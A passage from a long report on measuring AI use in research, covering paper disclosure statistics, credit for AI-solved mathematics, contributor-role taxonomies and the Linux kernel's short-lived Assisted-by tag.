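The same disclosures are much less useful for learning what authors did with AI. To find out what readers want to know, Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, from 1 (never needed) to 5 (always needed). The researchers rated each task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with high involvement, and with low involvement, where the AI does most of the work and the author checks it loosely.

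The average rating was 2.95. Low human involvement raised it by about 0.5 and high involvement lowered it by about 0.4. Opinions varied widely even about the same task, and 70 of the 109 participants had three years of research experience or less. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what the whole field expects, but the contrast with actual disclosures is large.

| Task | Rated need for disclosure (1–5) | Share of ICLR disclosures mentioning it | Share of EMNLP disclosures mentioning it |
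|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a paper | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Authors mostly disclosed using AI for editing, the task that readers cared about least. This may be because editing is the most common use, as Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest, or because authors are more willing to admit to it.

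The figures for synthetic data may also be low because of how Mohapatra and Pruthi searched. They instructed their model to skip mentions of AI in the methods, experiments and results sections, unless these were part of a separate disclosure. Their instructions for EMNLP gave a sentence about using GPT-4 to generate a dataset as an example of what not to count. This makes sense at conferences where language models are often the object of study, but a paper could describe its synthetic data fully in the methods section and still not be counted in the 2.1%. That figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many authors generated data with AI.

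Some of the disclosures were boilerplate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement in 95 ICLR submissions and checked that the papers did not simply share authors. According to the statement, a language model helped to refine the language but played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and the authors take full responsibility. An AI-text detector flagged the statement as AI-generated.

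All 95 copies of the statement could be true, since many authors probably did use a model only to polish their English. But an author who also used AI to choose the experiments could have pasted in the same paragraph, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. All 95 papers count as fully compliant in a disclosure rate, although the statement contains nothing specific to any of them.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how little the editing item adds. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if it splits authors evenly, and less as the split becomes more lopsided:

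H(q) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

Among ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mention editing and 16.1% mention code. Knowing whether a disclosure mentions editing therefore provides about 0.22 bits of information, while knowing whether it mentions code provides about 0.64 bits, nearly three times as much.

Most disclosures also lack a declaration of responsibility. In the survey, 71% of researchers wanted one, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures included one. The omission matters little, since authors are responsible whether or not they declare it.

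Almost half the ICLR disclosures list tasks for which the authors did not use AI. Survey participants thought this was the least necessary detail, but it is one of the most useful for measurement.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template that would collect these negative answers from everyone. For each of the tasks most in need of disclosure, authors would say that they had used AI, that they had not, or that the task did not apply to their paper. They would then describe how they had checked the AI's work. Mohapatra and Pruthi would put the template in the files that authors use to format their papers, which would make disclosures easier to compare but would also make it easier to leave the default wording in place. They also suggest a separate field on the submission form where authors would have to enter their own answers, which seems better for statistics.

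### The ACM stops asking about writing

By June 2026, the ACM had dropped its requirement to disclose AI help with writing. SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, includes the new text in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. Authors must still describe in detail in the methods section any AI use in the research itself, such as designing experiments, writing code or analysing data.

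Authors have good reasons to welcome the change, but it will make the disclosure statistics unreliable, as will the JAMA Network's new rules. Most disclosures are about editing, so disclosure rates should fall sharply at conferences that follow the ACM. The remaining disclosures will be spread through methods sections, where they are hardest to count and easiest to confuse with research about AI.

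In *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a general co-chair of RecSys 2027, an ACM conference on recommender systems, supports the change and would go further. The co-chair argues that a sentence about using ChatGPT to improve the writing "tells the reader almost nothing", and that authors may not know when they are using AI, since it is built into code editors, spreadsheets and reference managers. Instead of disclosures, the co-chair wants detailed logs of how a result was produced, including prompts, failed runs and discarded results.

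This argument is convincing for writing but less so for data and analysis, where the answer probably still varies between papers. Detailed logs would be excellent evidence for an auditor, but a researcher who wanted totals for thousands of papers would first have to classify the logs' contents.

The post ends by disclosing that AI wrote most of it and that the author spent about an hour on it instead of a full day or more. The time saved is the author's own guess, but it describes an effect of AI, which almost no disclosure in a paper does. None of the seven kinds of detail that Mohapatra and Pruthi looked for covers that effect.

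### Counting solved problems

Announcements of mathematical results have often led with AI's contribution. In 2026, frontier models began solving famous open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the change. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

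This is much stronger evidence of an effect than any number of disclosures, because it includes a baseline. At the old average of less than one a year, mathematicians would probably have resolved at most one of these problems in six months. The comparison doesn't rely on people's accounts of how they used AI, but it does require a fairly chosen list of problems. A problem that has just been solved attracts new papers, so a ranking that counted those papers would favour solved problems.

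*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using lists that mathematicians drew up before the AI results, such as the Millennium Prize problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it calls this a crude metric. Submissions to preprint servers have doubled in some areas in under a year, but the number of new papers is no substitute because it is a poor measure of their value.

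Counts of solved problems are less reliable when the list of open problems is uncertain. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand. A problem marked "open" on the site may already have a published solution that nobody has yet found. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

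The mathematician Terence Tao started a public page to track what AI contributes to these problems. *Scientific American* reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 of them to "solved" between October 2025 and early 2026, mostly by searching the literature. Finding forgotten proofs is useful, but in a graph of solved problems they would look like a burst of new mathematics unless the record separates old proofs from new ones, as Tao's page does.

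In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them and made at least some progress on about 9%. A headline about the release could use any of these percentages.

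Leech and colleagues also note that the results cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. That ranking comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which has language models compare problems in pairs and judge their importance, with the most weight given to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. ProofAtlas states that its ranking is not an expert consensus. There is no sign that the ranking is biased, but the figure of 90 measures AI's results against a list that AI helped to rank.

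Failed attempts also matter. If a hundred people try a model on a problem and only the one who succeeds reports it, a list of successes will make the model look far better than it is. OpenAI at least gave the number of problems it had tried. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set AI agents to work on 57,410 open problems, keeps a public record of failed attempts and counts a solution only if it passes a proof checker.

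### Who had the idea

A proof checker can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't show who thought of it. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Only ten results came with the prompts that produced them. For the rest, outsiders can't check whether someone at OpenAI suggested an approach to the model or only pasted in the question.

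An AI company benefits from crediting its model, whereas a journal author may fear that doing so will hurt them. Companies have given their models too much credit before. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. In fact, the model had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that solved the problems and that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing them, had not known about.

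OpenAI was more specific about ten results it published in August 2026. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company said that the model found the arguments, using tokens that would cost about $2,000, and that people then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. The statement makes the division of labour clear, but it is the company's account of its own product.

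Credit given to a model can also obscure the people whose work it built on. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite technique of his, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned by the solutions, which he called "deeply creative", and did not complain about credit. But a record marked only "solved by AI" leaves out his contribution. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work without listing their sources as co-solvers, but a count of AI-solved problems is supposed to show what AI added.

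Even the people closest to these results disagree about credit. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes a debate over the human and machine shares of a solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided who should get its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Math*.

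Academic authors' statements about AI use can be more persuasive than companies'. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. Authors who say this give up credit they could have claimed, so readers have less reason to suspect them of exaggerating AI's role.

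Their statement still leaves some room for judgment, because somebody chose the problem, decided that the model's answer was worth checking, and recognised that it worked. There is no standard definition for deciding whether this makes the paper "AI solved" or "AI assisted". One online tally uses three levels: the model produced the central argument, contributed essential steps to a proof led by humans, or did supporting work such as building search tools. The tally leaves out any paper whose authors say that the mathematics is theirs alone. Like any other count of disclosures, it depends on what authors choose to say, so it will miss those who don't disclose their use of AI.

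### STOC's rules and a proposal for declared classes

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a top conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee allows authors to use AI, but makes submissions public under their names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. These rules test whether the authors understand the paper, not how much of it they produced.

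STOC is an ACM conference, so the ACM's disclosure policy covers it too. Authors needn't mention AI help with the writing, but they must use the methods section to describe any AI help with the research. A paper that proves a theorem usually has no methods section, so the natural place for the disclosure is next to the proof or in the acknowledgements.

The computer scientist Uriel Feige proposed a more systematic approach in August 2026. Under the scheme in Feige (2026), *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, authors would declare which of four classes their paper belonged to:

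- **No AI.** The authors used no AI tools at all.
- **AI acknowledged.** AI's contribution was too small to earn a person a place among the authors, and every author contributed more than the AI did.
- **AI as a coauthor.** AI contributed enough to deserve authorship, and every human author also contributed significantly.
- **AI as the main contributor.** A person who had done the AI's part would be the leading author, and the human authors understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions.

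This is better for measurement than most disclosure rules in force because every paper gets an answer, including an explicit "no AI", and the classes rest on a judgment researchers already make about each other. That judgment is not very precise, though, and people often argue about who deserves to be an author.

The main weakness is that the classes would also decide which papers compete, because Feige suggests separate tracks, with the best papers in each accepted. Authors would then have a reason to declare whichever class had the weakest competition, and people who had quietly used AI might submit to a track for work without it. Feige wants submissions to carry their authors' names, so that authors can be held to their declarations. A conference could also collect the classes on the submission form without using them to sort papers, which would remove most of the incentive to cheat.

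The public list for STOC 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years. If authors had declared a class of AI use each year, the organisers could see how much of the growth came from papers in which AI did most of the work.

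## Contributor role lists and forms for describing AI's part

Feige's four classes would give each paper a single label. A list of tasks would give more detail. Journals already use one for people, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which has 14 fixed roles for stating what each contributor did. Its history shows how long a voluntary list takes to produce usable data and how far researchers can trust what authors enter.

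### How CRediT became data

PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, has described each author's tasks since 2003, at first with a list of five roles. Other journals made up their own lists. *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023) traces CRediT to a 2012 workshop at which Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, set out to replace these lists. CRediT's 14 roles came into general use in 2015, and PLOS switched to them in 2016. More than 120 journals had adopted them by early 2019, and Elsevier alone had introduced them at 1,200 journals by the end of that year. In 2022 CRediT became a US national standard, ANSI/NISO Z39.104.

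The roles are conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. The list does not define who counts as an author.

The best count of papers that use CRediT roles comes from a study cited in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026). The study found the roles in 848,841 articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024, or 22.5% of those whose full text was available in a large database. PLOS requires the roles in all its journals, while other publishers started on a smaller scale and without requiring them.

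How a publisher collects the roles determines whether anyone can analyse them. At PLOS, authors enter them in the submission system, so the publisher holds them as structured data. According to Hosseini and colleagues, many other publishers only ask for a written statement at the end of the manuscript, and the roles never reach the article's metadata. Until 2026, Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers and metadata for most scholarly papers, accepted only one role per contributor. That year, 11 years after CRediT's release, Crossref's *Schema 5.5 now available* announced that publishers could register several roles for the same person, using CRediT's terms. Registering them is optional.

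Without that register, researchers have had to extract the roles from the papers' text. In *Open Research Indicators*, Arthur, Barnett and colleagues tested this on 2023 articles from eight UK universities. One supplier's software found CRediT roles in 2,344 of about 12,600 papers (19%), and another's found them in 1,507 of 17,679 (9%). University staff then checked 150 papers from each set by hand. The first program had detected 93.5% of the papers with CRediT roles, and the second only 34.8%. Dividing each result by its detection rate gives about 20% and 24%, so most of the difference between the two suppliers' results came from their software.

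The 24% figure is sensitive to false positives, though. If the second program had also wrongly found roles in 3% of the other papers, the corrected figure would be about 17%. The program's makers have since raised its detection rate to 83%, but it now also produces more false positives.

Analysts need the same kind of correction for AI disclosures, but it is much harder to make. Anyone can check whether a paper contains a CRediT statement, but reading a paper will not reliably show whether its authors used AI without disclosing it.

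### What the roles show, and how reliable they are

Arthur and colleagues summarise several studies of contributor role data. Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto (2021) examined 30,054 PLOS articles from 2017 and 2018. Nearly all credited somebody with writing and conceptualization, while resources, validation, visualization and software appeared least often. As teams grow, the number of people doing some tasks keeps rising, while for others it levels off. Men were more likely than women to hold senior roles such as supervision. A later analysis of 714,732 Elsevier and PLOS articles found that social science papers have fewer authors, who each do more of the tasks.

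A count of papers could not have produced these findings about how scientists divide their work. Author order is a poor guide to who did what, because its meaning varies between disciplines and cultures. *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* cites Sauermann and Haeussler (2017) in arguing that CRediT reduces this confusion.

But the data come from the roles authors ticked, so the low figure for software could mean that few papers needed new code, or that authors who wrote code didn't think it worth mentioning. Larivière and colleagues warn that researchers in different disciplines may interpret the roles differently.

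People also disagree about which role a piece of work belongs to. Coles (2024) had researchers read detailed descriptions of other people's contributions and sort them into CRediT's categories. They agreed poorly on both the number and the type of roles, partly because categories such as supervision and project administration overlap. Honoré and colleagues (2020) found high agreement when they asked undergraduates in a biomedical training programme, and their mentors, who had been responsible for what. But the students and mentors had worked together and probably understood the categories in the same way, so this result is closer to the best case than to the usual one.

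Agreement does not help if authors have a reason to misreport. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) describes two old abuses that contribution statements are supposed to expose: gift authorship, which credits someone who contributed nothing, and ghost authorship, which omits someone who contributed a lot. A role list makes gift authorship slightly more awkward, since the guest author needs a role. But "resources" or "reviewing and editing" will usually be enough, and an outsider could hardly disprove either.

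Default ticking is a more innocent problem. The person who submits a paper may give everyone the same roles because that is easier than asking each co-author what they did. Readers can't easily tell this from real teamwork. Arthur and colleagues' own CRediT statement credits nine of the ten authors with validation and all ten with reviewing and editing. That may well be accurate, but a reader can't tell who did most of the checking.

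The rules behind the data have changed too. PLOS replaced its five roles with 14 in 2016. *Beyond authorship* (2025) explains that in May 2023 PLOS also replaced the ICMJE's authorship criteria with recommendations that promote CRediT. A change in the average author's recorded roles around those dates could therefore be due to the new rules alone.

### Four schemes for AI

Since 2024, several groups have designed similar lists for AI. Kari Weaver, then a librarian at the University of Waterloo, adapted CRediT for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework*. *GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)* (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) treats AI use as work that a researcher delegates. The STM Association, the publishers' trade association, produced *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). *AI Disclosure with DAISY*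 (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) presents a web form that writes a disclosure statement from an author's answers.

| Scheme | Activities that authors can report |
|---|---|
| AID | Conceptualization; methodology; information collection; data collection method; execution; data curation; data analysis; privacy and security; interpretation; visualization; review and editing; translation; project administration |
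| GAIDeT | Conceptualization; methodology; literature review; data management; software development and automation; writing and editing; supervision; ethics review |
| STM | Language editing; drafting; translation; refining data; illustrative images; visualizations of data; refining code; finding references; presenting AI-generated content as original data |
| DAISY | Ideation; coding assistance; analytical support; writing and drafting; figures and tables; language editing |

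An AID statement lists the tools used, then gives pairs of headings and descriptions in fixed punctuation so that a program can read it. AID has no heading for drafting, presumably because Weaver adjusted CRediT's roles to reflect that AI cannot be an author. Someone whose chatbot wrote the introduction must report that under "review and editing" or leave it out. Authors who used no AI omit the statement, so AID, like the kernel's tag, has no "none" value.

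On GAIDeT's online form, researchers enter who delegated the work, which model they used and which tasks they handed over, and the form generates a declaration. Its designers say in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* that it is meant to help honest researchers and cannot guarantee verification.

STM's list covers only manuscript preparation and leaves each publisher to decide what authors must declare. Its last category is AI-generated content passed off as real data, which STM thinks publishers should prohibit. Hardly anyone who did this would declare it, so the number of declarations would stay near zero however common the fraud was.

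Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested the DAISY form with 31 academics, who each chose a paper they had helped to write. They first wrote a disclosure unaided, after reading a short definition of what one should contain, and then used the form. The average length rose from 260 characters to 388. The unaided statements contained an average of 1.9 of six details that publishers ask for, and those produced with the form contained 4.4. The share saying where in the paper AI had been used rose from 16% to 81%, and the share saying how much from 13% to 74%. The share giving the purpose of the AI use rose only from 77% to 84%.

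Everyone used the form last, so some of this improvement must come from having a second attempt. One researcher scored all the statements. The test shows that a form gets authors to write more complete statements, which is useful, but nobody checked whether the statements were true.

One participant's answers show the effect of the form more clearly than the averages do. Without the form, this author reported using ChatGPT for grammar edits. With the form, the same author reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten some of the same paper's text and generated or revised several figures or tables. If a journal introduced such a form, it would record a rise in AI drafting even if authors worked exactly as before.

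Any form filled in at submission is limited by what people remember of work they may have done months earlier. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people did writing and idea-generation tasks with and without AI. A week later, participants often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was theirs or the AI's, and they were least accurate when they had combined their own work with the AI's.

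*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that disclosures organised by research stage would produce data on AI use over time as a by-product of compliance. It also predicts that under a voluntary rule, authors will disclose low-risk uses most often and high-risk uses least. The ICLR disclosures, which mostly mention editing, fit this prediction but can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many ICLR authors used AI for each task.

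### One paper under three schemes

Suppose two researchers, Rivera and Chen, write a paper. Rivera drafts it in Spanish and has a model translate it into English. The model also writes all the analysis code, which Chen tests and runs, and proposes one of the paper's three hypotheses, which Rivera decides to include.

| What AI did | CRediT | GAIDeT | STM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated the draft | Rivera: original draft | Writing and editing | Translation |
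| Wrote the analysis code | Chen: software | Software development and automation | Out of scope |
| Proposed a hypothesis | Rivera: conceptualization | Conceptualization | Out of scope |

The CRediT statement would be the same if the authors had not used AI. Chen qualifies for the software role because that role includes testing existing code. CRediT also counts substantial translation as part of writing the original draft, so a colleague who had translated the paper could have held that role, but the statement does not record a translation done by a model.

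GAIDeT records all three uses, as well as the model and the person who delegated the work. Its categories don't show that AI wrote all of the code but suggested only one hypothesis, although the authors could add this in an optional comment. They also don't show whether anyone tested the code. CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, a copy of the GAIDeT form with the original wording, generates a statement that all the tasks were performed "under full human supervision". Chen could submit that statement, and so could an author who ran the code without looking at it.

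STM's scheme leaves out the two uses most likely to affect the findings. It covers using AI to make code more readable, but explicitly excludes using it to write new code for the research. A count based on STM's categories would record this paper's AI use as translation.

The other two schemes, AID and DAISY, have different gaps. AID has headings for the hypothesis and the translation, but the code could go under "data analysis" or under "data collection method", which includes software used in the study. DAISY asks for the level of AI support for each activity (none, low, medium or high), so it would show high support for coding and low support for ideas, but it has no heading for translation. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) would record control and evaluation separately from generation. That might distinguish Mirończuk's two authors,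 one of whom judges each source while the other accepts the model's selection.

Weaver and one of GAIDeT's designers, Natalia Tsybuliak, are now working with others on a common standard. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes 18 categories, including hypothesis development, computer code and translation, which would cover all three uses in the example. But authors would have to disclose a use only if it substantially shaped or replaced human judgment, or otherwise had a substantial influence on the research or its reporting. The test is whether a reader or reviewer in the same field would reasonably need to know. Rivera and Chen would clearly have to disclose the code and probably the hypothesis. The translation is less clear, and the drafters expect fields to differ, with philosophers more likely than others to care about AI's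 influence on wording. The same paper could therefore be counted as having two uses of AI in one field and three in another.

The draft also considers requiring a statement from everyone. Authors with nothing to report would write, "The authors did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure." This would remove most of the doubt about what a missing statement means, although it covers both authors who used no AI and those who used a little. Weaver and colleagues list the objections that a requirement would burden authors and publishers, single out AI, and perhaps become obsolete once AI use is normal. For measurement, the case for requiring the statement is strong, since the burden is one sentence. According to *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026), the team held a second consultation from July to October 2026 and plans to refine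 a draft, called the "Vancouver Standard", by early 2027.

### Should CRediT include AI?

Adding AI to CRediT would be simpler than building a separate system, because submission systems already handle CRediT roles and Crossref can now store them. Suchikova and colleagues see the absence of AI from CRediT as a gap. But the improvements that Crossref lists for schema 5.5 do not include a field for AI use, so even a well-structured AI statement may end up as a paragraph in a PDF.

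The main objection to giving AI a contributor role is that whoever holds a role should be able to answer for the work, which is also why journals object to listing AI as an author. This doesn't fully rule out such roles for AI, because CRediT also describes contributors who are not authors. But a technician credited this way can still explain what they did and be held to it, which a model cannot.

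Hosseini and colleagues, who include members of the committee that manages CRediT, also raise practical objections to revising it. They acknowledge AI's growing part in research, but say that researchers have proposed too many different changes for one list to satisfy everyone, that frequent updates would make the roles less useful across disciplines, and that a revision would need resources that are currently unavailable. The 14 roles have not changed since 2015, which helps anyone comparing papers from different years.

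A reasonable compromise would keep the roles and add a field to each one for whether the person used AI. Chen would still hold the software role and be answerable for the code, but the role would be marked as AI-assisted. Analysts could then count AI-assisted software separately from AI-assisted editing. Bioregistry's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy* already describes GAIDeT as an extension to CRediT with its own identifiers, so databases could link the two. The counts would still depend on Chen reporting AI use honestly and on teams choosing the same role for the same work.

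## The Linux kernel's tag for AI-assisted code

Journals have had to add forms and sections to collect disclosures, but a software project can use the message that stays attached to each code change. In 2026 the Linux kernel project asked contributors to add one line about AI to that message. The maintainers decided to drop the rule six months after it first appeared in a release.

### From email to permanent history

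A contributor sends a change, or patch, by email to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the part of the kernel it affects. Other developers reply with criticism, the contributor posts new versions, and if a maintainer accepts the patch, they apply it to their own copy of the source code. The patch then usually spends some time in linux-next, a test version that combines the maintainers' copies. Every nine or ten weeks Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, takes in the waiting changes during a two-week merge window. After that he accepts mainly fixes and issues a release candidate each week until the new version is ready.

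Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, keeps the commit message, including any trailers at its end. It drops notes that the contributor typed below a line of three dashes in the email. The cover letter, an introductory email sent with a series of patches, usually stays out of the history too. The mailing list's public archive keeps all of these.

Every commit needs a Signed-off-by trailer. By adding it, the signer certifies that they may contribute the code under the terms of a short legal text, the Developer Certificate of Origin. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own trailers, so the list of names should show the patch's route to Torvalds. Steven Rostedt, a maintainer, suggested in 2025 that signing off should also mean the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it.

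The project can enforce its Signed-off-by rule because anyone can see when that trailer is missing, but a patch with its AI tag left out looks the same as one written without AI.

### How the rule came about

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, revealed in a conference talk that he had used an LLM to generate a kernel patch. Rostedt had accepted the patch without knowing this, and later wrote that if he had known, he would have examined it more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake.

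Two proposals followed the next month. Gilbert suggested a "Generated-by" trailer with the name and version of any tool that had written a substantial part of a patch, and the prompt where possible. The trailer would let people who worried about copyright trace AI-written code, and let developers find every patch from a tool that kept missing the same kind of check. Levin (2025) proposed in *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* that AI assistants identify themselves in the existing Co-developed-by trailer, which normally names a human co-author.

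Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that most developers favoured recording the tool in the patch itself. Kees Cook at first asked what anyone would do with such a tag, but came to see its value for finding all the patches that one tool had created. Jakub Kicinski argued that the information mattered only during review. The developers could not agree on which uses of tools should be disclosed. Levin gave the example of a checker for the Rust programming language that suggests a corrected line of code and, with one option switched on, applies the correction itself, and asked whether he should credit it for writing code.

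At their summit in December 2025, the maintainers agreed that people must remain accountable for their patches, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin offered to write this up without committing to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin's patch, *Add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, became the policy that shipped with Linux 7.0 on 12 April 2026. Under the policy, contributors should add a trailer in the form "Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION".

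At first, contributors who followed the policy got an error from the script that checks kernel contributions for mistakes, which treated the new tag as a non-standard signature with an invalid email address. Levin (2026) fixed this in March in *Add support for Assisted-by tag*. The main guide for contributors did not mention the tag, so Corbet, in *Add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, added a paragraph warning that failure to use it "may impede the acceptance of your work". He hoped that "a few more contributors" would see it there.

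Corbet posted Brauner's shorter form, "Assisted-by: LLM", on 22 July 2026. He was nervous about applying the change because he did not think it was his role to set such a policy. The change went in, but the kernel documentation still let contributors add the names of specialised analysis tools.

### How many commits carried the tag

Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* on the Linux news site LWN, found the tag on 31 of the release's 14,251 commits. He added that many contributors had clearly been leaving it out when they should have used it. In October, Levin proposed removing the requirement and put the share of tagged commits at about 10% for version 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

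| Commits counted | Total | With the tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7.0 | 14,251 | 31 | 0.2% |
| In linux-next, waiting for version 7.1 (April) | Over 12,000 | 105 | Under 0.9% |
| Version 7.2, first release candidate (July) | About 14,000 | 706 | About 5% |
| Version 7.3, up to the seventh release candidate (October) | 18,533 | About 1,850 | About 10% |

The totals leave out merge commits, which only join two lines of development. The 7.2 total should leave them out too, but it is calculated from Corbet's rounded 5%. The rows also cover different parts of the development cycle. The 7.2 figure includes only the merge window, while the 7.3 figure also includes about six weeks of fixes. If developers use AI more for fixes than for new features, that alone would make the 7.3 share higher.

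The tagged share of commits rose about 46-fold between 7.0 and 7.3. AI use could have risen that fast only if AI had helped with at most 2.2% of the commits in 7.0, because the share of commits made with AI help cannot exceed 100%. That seems too low, since most contributors work for companies, many of which were already pushing their developers to use AI in 2025. More probably, contributors became much better at reporting AI use. The policy was new in 7.0, so many of them must have written their patches before hearing of it. The script and the guide then improved, and some coding tools add the trailer automatically. The rise in the tagged share is therefore a poor estimate of the growth in AI use.

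Other trailers were far more common. In version 7.0, 54% of commits had a Reviewed-by trailer, which names a colleague who has checked the patch. Contributors have good reason to include it because it makes a patch more likely to be accepted, whereas an AI tag could make acceptance less likely.

The kernel's history also contains figures that do not depend on disclosure. Version 7.0 had 489 first-time contributors, compared with 262 in version 5.12 (Corbet 2021, *Some 5.12 development statistics*). Corbet would not be surprised if many of the newcomers were using LLMs to find bugs and write patches that they could not have managed alone. But he calls this guesswork, and there could be other explanations. If every newcomer had said whether they used AI, the project could have compared those who did with those who did not.

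Torvalds also had only impressions to go on. When the second release candidate of 7.3 came out unusually large, he wrote that "we'll obviously all blame it on AI", with a winking emoticon. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* pointed out that anyone could have counted the tags among its 615 commits. In August, Torvalds had seriously attributed many of the fixes in an earlier candidate to AI review tools. TNW distinguishes AI that reviews code from AI that writes it, but a plain "LLM" tag can't show which was used.

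### The argument in July 2026

Brauner, who proposed the shorter tag, thought that naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". In the discussion that followed, he called the tag noise in the changelog and asked why it had to end up in the permanent history if it was useful mainly during review. He would have preferred to leave the matter to the subsystems, the parts of the kernel with their own maintainers and customs. He did not believe that anyone would enforce a detailed rule everywhere, and he did not want to chase people in his own subsystem.

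That arrangement makes sense for reviewers, but for measurement it would have been worse than a weak common rule, because a subsystem that stopped asking for disclosure would appear to have stopped using AI. Another participant thought the whole kernel should have one very simple rule or no tags at all.

Enforcement was the hardest problem. One developer wrote that a contributor can deny using an LLM, and that even when a patch shows many signs of LLM use, "there is no definite proof". This had probably already happened in the memory-management code. When Layton complained about poor compliance, Kroah-Hartman still proposed getting people to follow the rule.

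Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another maintainer, saw no difference between tagging an LLM and tagging a compiler or a search engine. He only wanted a proper patch. He thought that bad AI patches were usually easy to spot from their overblown descriptions, useless comments and random renaming of variables. He suggested that if people wanted a label, the kernel's AI review program, Sashiko, could add a warning, which he thought would probably be more reliable than asking contributors. That might be true for careless work, but a developer who uses a model well leaves few of these signs, so a count of Sashiko's warnings would measure sloppiness more than AI use.

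Some developers wanted more detail about what the AI had done. A memory-management developer gave four examples of what a tag might record, ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the project's infrastructure, had already tried a version of this on b4, a program for handling emailed patches. His commit included the line "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and he found it easy to get the coding agent to write it.

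Theodore Ts'o had raised the same question in March. He had written a patch to fix problems that an AI reviewer flagged in a kernel commit. The patch's code contained no LLM output, but its commit message quoted the AI's concerns. Ts'o saw a big difference between that and an assistant that writes new code "out of whole cloth", and asked whether the tag should reflect it. Levin suggested using Reported-by instead, the trailer that already credits people and automated testers for finding bugs. Under that convention, a count of Assisted-by tags would not have included Ts'o's patch.

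By 7 July Brauner had said that the developers could merge his simple version first and discuss in a separate patch how the LLM was used. They decided to abandon the tag before they had adopted any list of tasks.

### What each format would allow a statistician to count

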